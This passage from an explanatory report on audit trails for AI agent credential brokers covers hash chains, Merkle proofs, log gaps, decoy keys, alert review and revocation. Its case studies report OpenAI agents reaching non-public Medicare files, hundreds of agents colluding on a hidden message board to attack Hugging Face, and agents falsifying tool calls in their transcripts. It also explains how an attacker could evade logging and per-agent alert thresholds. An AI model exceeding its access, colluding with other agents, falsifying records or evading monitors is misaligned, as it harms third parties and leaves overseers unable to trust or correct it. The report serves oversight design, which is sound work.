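That exception lets low-risk reads continue when the queue is full, but apparently not when the database write fails. If the gateway can't write a decision and its audit entry to the database, it denies the call, even if it's a low-risk read. The guide's closing advice makes this less clear by allowing low-risk reads whenever the "audit/event pipeline" is unavailable. AegisAgent claims that a test backs every rule in the guide, but the tests it lists don't cover a full queue or a failed audit write.

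Letting reads continue when the broker can't write to the log is risky because a read may leave no other trace. If an agent copies a customer's address to an attacker, the log may hold the only evidence, since the address itself hasn't changed. An attacker could therefore fill the log on purpose and then read data without being recorded. The argument for allowing reads anyway is that they change nothing and many agents spend most of their time reading.

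Hartman's total stop is therefore the better default for a broker, particularly one that issues tokens, because a single unrecorded token could be used for many reads. Exempting reads seems reasonable for information that everyone in the company can already see, or for services that keep a good log of their own. A second log destination is usually better than either approach because it avoids most of the stoppages. NIST lists an alternate logging capability as another optional extension.

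### Hash chains

Once the broker has saved an entry, the log still needs protection against later changes. A hash chain makes many of them detectable. It gives each entry a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. For the standup post, the log might contain three entries, shown here with invented, shortened hashes.

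| *i* | Entry *e*ᵢ | How the log computes the hash | Stored hash *h*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The standup agent asks to post | SHA-256(*h*₀ \|\| *e*₁) | `4b1f` |
| 2 | The broker issues a token | SHA-256(*h*₁ \|\| *e*₂) | `c07a` |
| 3 | Slack's log shows one post | SHA-256(*h*₂ \|\| *e*₃) | `92de` |

An auditor starts from *h*₀, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. Whether this exposes a change depends on what the attacker did and on whether the auditor has a separate copy of the latest hash, `92de`.

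| What the attacker does | Check of the log alone | Check with `92de` kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 | Detects it: the new *h*₂ isn't `c07a` | Detects it |
| Deletes entry 2 | Detects it: *h*₁ and entry 3 don't give `92de` | Detects it |
| Deletes entry 3 | Finds nothing wrong | Detects it: the log ends at `c07a` |
| Edits entry 2 and recomputes *h*₂ and *h*₃ | Finds nothing wrong | Detects it: the log no longer ends at `92de` |

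A hash chain stays valid when entries are cut from the end, so a reader can't detect the cut from the log alone. Anyone who controls the store can also change an old entry and recompute every later hash, because SHA-256 uses no secret key.

Kodathala's gateway includes a sequence number in each hash. Its checking function reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry. Another function returns the latest hash so the operator can copy it to write-once storage or a public log. Kodathala acknowledges that only an outside copy like this can expose a rewrite of the whole database.

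The outside copy protects the entries that existed when the operator made it. If the log gains *r* entries a second and the operator copies the latest hash every *T* seconds, an attacker can remove or rewrite up to *r* × *T* recent entries undetected. At five entries a second, that is 18,000 entries with an hourly copy and 300 with a copy every minute. The operator of a busy broker should therefore copy the hash often, which takes little space because a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long.

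A chain also can't restore what it shows to be missing. The investigator needs a second copy of the entries for that.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To confirm the first of a million entries, an auditor who trusts only the latest hash needs all the others, and many of those may concern other people.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, considered a log whose operator might be dishonest. The operator must be able to prove that a particular entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with the one an auditor saw earlier. To allow this, they arranged the hashes in a tree, called a Merkle tree, instead of a line.

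transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records:

```
                   H = hash(C, G)
                 /                \
      C = hash(A, B)          G = hash(D, F)
        /        \              /        \
       A          B            D          F
   record 1   record 2     record 3   record 4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of the individual records. H, the hash at the top, depends on all four records, so changing any of them changes H.

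Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of H and wants to confirm record 3. The operator supplies the record along with F and C. The auditor then

1. hashes record 3 to get D
2. hashes D and F together to get G
3. hashes C and G together and compares the result with H.

If they match, record 3 is in the log, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other three records. Such a proof takes about log₂ *n* hashes for a tree with *n* entries. For a million entries, 20 hashes are enough, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

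The tree can also show that the log has only grown. When the log had two records, its top hash was C. An auditor who saved C then needs only G from the operator to check this, because hashing C and G together gives the new top hash, H. The first two records must still be in place, or their part of the tree wouldn't produce C.

RFC 9162, an IETF specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same two kinds of proof. It also adds one prefix to single records and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

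Crosby and Wallach reported more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second when they presented the work. At that rate, a broker that writes an intent and an outcome for every call could log 175 agents making five calls a second each. The figures are from 2009, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid the technique today.

Both kinds of proof help only if someone asks for them, so Crosby and Wallach's design relies on auditors who keep challenging the operator. Google, describing similar logs, expects ordinary clients to do the lightweight checks and a few dedicated auditors to do those that require downloading the whole dataset. The auditors also have to compare the top hashes they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different auditors different versions of the log.

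A company that audits its own broker probably doesn't need a tree. A laptop can recompute a chain of a million short entries in seconds, and the company is entitled to read all of them. A tree is more useful for a hosted broker, whose customers may want to check their own entries without seeing anyone else's.

### Who controls the log

An outside copy of the hash protects the log only if the attacker can't change that copy too. Hartman requires the audit trail to be in a separate trust boundary from the components that make decisions and deliver credentials. Those components can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones. An attacker who takes over one of them can therefore add false entries, but the true ones from before the attack remain.

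Hartman suggests storage that blocks deletion, such as Amazon S3 with Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting a file for a set period. Crosby and Wallach point out that write-only products are secure only if they work correctly. A hash chain with an outside copy lets an auditor check the contents without relying on the product, so it makes sense to use both.

The separation between the broker and its log is weakest on a home computer and in a hosted service. On a home computer, both are on one machine, so an attacker who fully controls it controls both. The owner could at least send the latest hash to an email account that the agent can't reach. In a hosted service, the provider runs both the broker and the log, so the customer should regularly receive the latest hash and store it.

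The draft is inconsistent about whether an operator has to use a hash chain. In his section on the audit trail, Hartman writes that hash chaining verifies the log's integrity, and in his list of threats he names it as a defence against tampering. But his feature list puts it in the highest of the three levels, and the minimum deployment needs only an append-only log with structured entries. Operators have little reason to wait until the highest level to add the chain, since it takes a few lines of code. Arranging the outside copy and getting somebody to check it is more work, and Hartman doesn't mention either in the draft.

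### Events that never reach the log

An intact hash chain proves nothing about events that were never logged. Vault exempts some API endpoints from its audit log, including those for locking and unlocking the store and for replacing the keys that unlock it. To find out who locked Vault, an investigator would need another source, such as the server's own logs.

Configuration can also leave gaps in the log. The paid edition of Vault lets administrators filter which entries each destination receives. HashiCorp's *Filter syntax for audit data* gives an example in which one destination takes entries with a value below 10 and another takes those above 10, so an entry with a value of exactly 10 goes to neither. An administrator can prevent this by naming a fallback destination for entries that match no filter. Without one, Vault counts the lost entries but doesn't keep their contents. HashiCorp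 also warns about a setting that removes chosen fields before Vault writes an entry. A hash chain computed after filtering and field removal would not reveal the missing data, because every hash would still match.

One remedy is to number each request on arrival, before any filter applies, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. Numbering can't reveal calls that bypass the broker. To find those, an investigator has to compare the broker's log with the service's own, as Hartman recommends.

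An operator can also make harmless test requests and look for them in the log. The tests should cover every kind of event, including refusals, expired approvals and emergency overrides, because a bad filter usually drops a whole category. Test requests are less likely to reveal occasional losses. If a fault drops one entry in 100 at random, there is still about a 37 per cent chance that 100 test requests will all appear in the log (0.99¹⁰⁰).

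An empty overnight log can mean either that the broker received no requests or that its log was disconnected. If the broker writes a short entry every minute, even when idle, the operator can tell whether logging stopped and roughly when.

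## How people use the trail to oversee agents

A complete log gives people control over an agent only when they read it and act on it. They do so to detect misuse, reconstruct an incident, withdraw access or decide who is responsible. Detection usually has to come first, because people can't reconstruct an incident they haven't noticed.

### Comparing the broker's log with the service's

A call that bypasses the broker can show up only in the service's own log, so Hartman recommends searching there for calls that didn't come through the broker's proxy or use a token the broker issued.

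For the standup agent's Slack account, the comparison might give any of these results:

| Broker's log | Slack's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Token issued at 09:00:00 | One post at 09:00:04 | Normal use |
| Token issued at 09:00:00 | 300 posts by 09:01:00 | Misuse of a valid token, or a fault in the agent |
| Token issued at 09:00:00 | No post | The agent failed, or Slack's log is incomplete |
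| No token issued | One post at 09:20:00 | Somebody or something used another credential |

The last row is the most urgent because it suggests a working key exists outside the broker. The check is much harder if agents and people share an account, since a post that Maria typed herself would look like a bypass.

Without a shared token ID, software has to match the two logs by account, action and time, so a stray call made during a real token's lifetime looks legitimate. A 60-second token is valid about 0.01 per cent of the time if the agent gets one a week, but half the time if it gets one every two minutes. At the higher rate, about half of all stray calls made at random moments would look legitimate.

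### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, which Hartman calls a canary, is a key in the credential store that no legitimate task needs. Any access to it raises an alert and ends the session. Hartman includes decoys in his minimum deployment, which makes sense because they take little effort to set up and rarely raise false alarms. A backup job that reads every secret would trigger one, though, so the operator has to plan for such jobs.

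Decoys work better the more keys a thief takes. Suppose a store holds 40 real keys and two decoys that look like them. A thief who takes one key at random has about a 5 per cent chance of taking a decoy. One who takes ten has a 42 per cent chance of taking at least one, and one who takes everything is certain to.

Agents in CB4A can't reach the vault, so a decoy there mainly detects an attacker who has taken over the vault or the credential delivery point. The operator would also need decoys in places such as settings files to catch an agent that searches its own machine for keys. Hartman also suggests placing decoys at the services. Decoys won't catch an attacker who gets the agent to misuse a permission it already has.

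### Patterns across several agents

Some misuse is visible only across several agents. Suppose a company raises an alert when an agent reads more than 100 customer records in an hour. Twenty agents could each read 50 records in that hour, 1,000 in total, without triggering an alert. To catch this, software has to total the reads by something the agents share, such as the user, the set of records or the data's destination.

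An attacker can evade any single way of grouping agents' activity. Totals by user miss an attack spread across 20 agents that work for 20 different people. Totals by customer database catch it, but may also raise an alert at the end of every month, when the finance team's agents all read the same accounts.

Hartman also wants the broker to look for requests that don't fit the agent's task. A standup agent's request for administrator access to GitHub is easy to judge, but a request to read a second Slack channel is much harder, since the agent may need that channel for the summary.

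### Reviewing 200 calls out of 200,000

All these checks produce alerts that somebody has to read. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 calls a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its reviewers have time for 200. At one minute a call, that is more than three hours of work. If they choose the calls at random, the chance that they see at least one harmful call is

1 − (1 − 20/200,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

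At that rate they would wait about 50 days, on average, for the first one.

Now suppose a rule first selects 2,000 suspicious calls, and these include 15 of the harmful ones. The reviewers read one in ten of the selected calls, so each harmful call has a 90 per cent chance of escaping them. The chance that they see at least one is about

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79 per cent.

This assumes that the reviewers recognise a harmful call when they see it. The last column shows what happens if they recognise only half.

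| What the reviewers read | Chance of seeing a harmful call | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 calls at random | 2% | 1% |
| 200 of the 2,000 selected calls | 79% | 54% |
| All 2,000 selected calls | 100% | Over 99% |

The third option takes 33 hours of reading a day, so it needs four or five full-time reviewers. More than 99 per cent of what they read would be harmless, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading carefully, as they do with approval prompts.

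Even the second option leaves most of the harm unseen, because reviewers would read only 1.5 of the 20 harmful calls on average. Finding one call may lead to the others if the same agent made them. The five calls that the rule missed never reach a reviewer. If reviewers also read 20 unselected calls a day, they would find one of those five about once in 2,000 days, so random checks are a poor way to find rare harm. They are better for finding common faults. The rule probably improves most when an incident is discovered some other way.

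### Who noticed the Medicare breach, and when

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files in an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending as part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, so in UTC the breach happened on 18 June.

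| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent reaches the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

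OpenAI's records must have contained evidence of the breach for almost eight weeks before anyone there identified it. The company found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review billions of earlier runs. It told the agency four weeks later, writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that.

The agency doesn't seem to have noticed the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems missed the breach. It's unclear whether the portal recorded the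 access and nobody checked the records, or whether it recorded nothing useful.

OpenAI's account of the records also changed. In its email to the agency, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. A later company statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. OpenAI may have found more evidence in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email could have left stolen credentials in use.

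Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and that it now notifies people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI also monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. That is one case, described by the company, but it suggests that reading the records sooner helped a great deal.

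Reviewing old records is expensive. OpenAI said its review costs more than US$500,000 a day, with about 7,000 processors working through 50 petabytes of data. The review covers testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

### Reconstructing an incident

To trace a single bad Slack post, an investigator can start from Slack's log entry, find the token behind it, and follow the correlation ID back to the request, the decision and Maria's instruction. The investigator then works forwards to see what else the agent did with the same access. This may mean reading a dozen entries.

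In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

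| Investigators' question | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents tell one another? | A copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, probably a small minority |
| What did each agent do, and why? | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, and possibly a few agents |
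| When did each action happen? | Approximate start and end times for each transcript | The time of each action |
| Are the records genuine? | OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts | Proof that no agent had altered them |

The missing times made it hard to put events in order. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times, and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. A broker that recorded the time of each call would have supplied the missing times for every call it handled, but not for calls that bypassed it.

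Doubts about authenticity were more serious. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out a successful change that left no trace. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. These are good reasons to keep the audit trail where agents can't reach it and to copy other evidence as soon as an incident comes to light.

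The choice of records also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection would miss agents that helped in ways nobody had thought to search for. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, including some transcripts from the first set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

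The messages and transcripts together showed who had influenced whom. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from the same coordinating agent. Someone reading the transcripts one at a time could easily have missed this.

No person could read all the material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse it, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. AI reviewers are probably unavoidable at this scale, so people need to check a sample of their work against the original records.

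Hugging Face had its own records of the same attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and the connections between them exposed the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, building a timeline and listing the credentials involved. The commercial models that the company tried first had refused to process the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. An organisation that plans to use AI in an investigation should test it on realistic records beforehand.

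### Withdrawing access

When an agent misbehaves, somebody has to cut off its access, including any access it has passed on. Suppose the planning agent from the standup example turns out to be compromised at 09:00:20, and the trail lists these live tokens:

| Token | Holder | Where its authority comes from | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Planning agent | Maria | 09:10:00 |
| T2 | Posting agent | Maria, through T1 | 09:01:00 |
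| T3 | Research agent | Maria, through T1 | 09:05:00 |
| T4 | Posting agent | Ana | 09:01:00 |

The operator should first block new requests from the planning agent, because otherwise the agent could replace tokens as fast as the operator revokes them. The operator should then revoke T1 and the tokens that depend on it, T2 and T3, and search again in case a sub-agent passed on its access in the meantime.

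Whether to revoke T4 is a harder decision. Its authority comes from Ana, so nothing in the delegation chain is a reason to revoke it. But the posting agent has been taking instructions from a compromised agent and may now misuse T4 too. Revoking T4 is safer if Ana's work can wait.

In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it. In one of their tests, the broker refused a token whose parent it had revoked. The credential delivery point in Hartman's CB4A draft tracks every token it issues, so it can list the live ones, but the draft doesn't link a sub-agent's token to its parent's.

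Revocation also takes effect late at services that reuse the results of earlier permission checks. Let

- *L* be the time left before the token expires
- *N* be the time the revocation takes to reach the system that the service consults
- *C* be how long the service reuses an old result.

The service may have checked the token just before the news arrived, so the agent can keep using it for up to *N* + *C*. If the service still enforces the expiry time, the agent can't use the token after *L*, so the longest delay is the smaller of *L* and *N* + *C*.

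| Time left on the token | Time for the news to arrive | How long the service reuses a result | Longest delay | Calls at five a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 40 seconds | 200 |
| 1 hour | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 310 seconds | 1,550 |
| 1 hour | 10 seconds | Until the token expires | 1 hour | 18,000 |

Revocation hardly matters for a 60-second token, which is why Hartman makes short lifetimes his main control. He mentions three revocation strategies for operators to choose from but doesn't describe them. If a service responds unreliably to revocation, he suggests sending calls to it through the broker's proxy, which can stop forwarding them.

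The trail also determines how many long-lived keys the organisation has to replace. If it shows which keys an intruder touched, replacing those may be enough. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began a wider replacement as a precaution, which is sensible when nobody can be sure the record is complete. Replacing keys does not undo what the agent has already done, so the operator still has to delete the posts and warn the people affected.

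### Deciding who is responsible

An audit trail shows who made which decision, so reviewers can use it to find the right person. Identifying that person does not establish that they were at fault.

| What the record shows | Whose decision to examine |
|---|---|
| The user asked for the harmful action | The user |
| A rule allowed something the organisation meant to forbid | The administrator who wrote the rule |
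| A person approved the request | The approver, and whoever set the number of requests they had to handle |
| The agent got round the broker | The operator who left the route open, and the agent's developer |
| An alert arrived and nobody read it | Whoever was responsible for staffing the review |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. If the approver had to answer 200 requests a day, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process, but the approver is easy to blame because their name is in the log.

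In the Medicare case, the agent's assigned task helped to establish who was responsible. IT-Online reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research question to answer from published statistics. No outside user had asked for the files, so responsibility for the agent's conduct fell on OpenAI, which apologised. The government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. The agency also has to explain the weakness in its portal, but that weakness doesn't excuse OpenAI.

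A service may be unable to tell from its own log which agents were responsible for an attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could describe thousands of actions but didn't know which model had carried them out. Only the developer's records could connect those actions to particular agents and their tasks.

A common way to identify agents would help services with this. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how existing identity standards could apply to agents and how to connect an agent's recorded actions to the person who authorised them. The paper is a request for comments on a possible project and imposes no requirements. Even a good standard would mostly help with agents that follow the rules, because an agent that uses a stolen key also uses the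 identity attached to that key.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
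| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor its use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period for the logs must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, though other laws, especially data protection laws, can change it.

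These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that posts standup summaries almost certainly isn't. The duties aren't in force yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

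Even then, a company could comply with a weaker log than a good broker would keep. Article 12 describes what the records are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require a hash chain, and neither it nor Article 19 requires a system to stop when logging fails.

Six months may also be too short. The Medicare breach came to light within eight weeks, but OpenAI's wider review goes back to November 2025. If the company had kept records for only six months, it would have lost those from the first five months of that period by October 2026. The Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Both incidents involved internal training or evaluation, so the logging duties probably wouldn't have applied even if they had been in force in the countries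 concerned.

### False assurance and surveillance

A log can give an organisation a false sense of security. Managers may conclude that somebody is overseeing the agents because logging is on, every entry is intact and the company complies with the law. Yet the reviewers in the 200,000-call example could read 200 random entries every working day and usually find nothing for weeks.

An organisation can answer this objection by measuring how well its review works. It can plant harmless calls that imitate misuse and count how many its reviewers report, and it can record how long each real incident took to detect and respond to. In the Medicare case, those figures would have been about eight weeks for OpenAI to find the breach and four more to report it. An organisation that has done neither doesn't know whether its log is useful for detection.

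The other objection is that recording an agent's actions also records the person it works for. Maria's entries show when she starts work, which colleagues she writes to and perhaps that she asked for help with a sick-leave form. A manager could use the security log to rank staff by how many tasks they delegate. Workers who expect this may switch to personal accounts and unapproved agents, so the broker would record less.

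The EU AI Act gives workers some protection. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so software that scored employees from a broker's log could be high-risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. But a manager who reads the log without AI has to comply only with data protection and employment law.

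A company can make casual snooping harder by showing reviewers a code instead of an employee's name until they find something suspicious. It could then require two people to approve looking up the name, and record each lookup in a log that employees' representatives can inspect. An investigator can still trace a harmful call to a person. The codes work less well in a small team, where reviewers may recognize someone from a task such as posting the standup summary.
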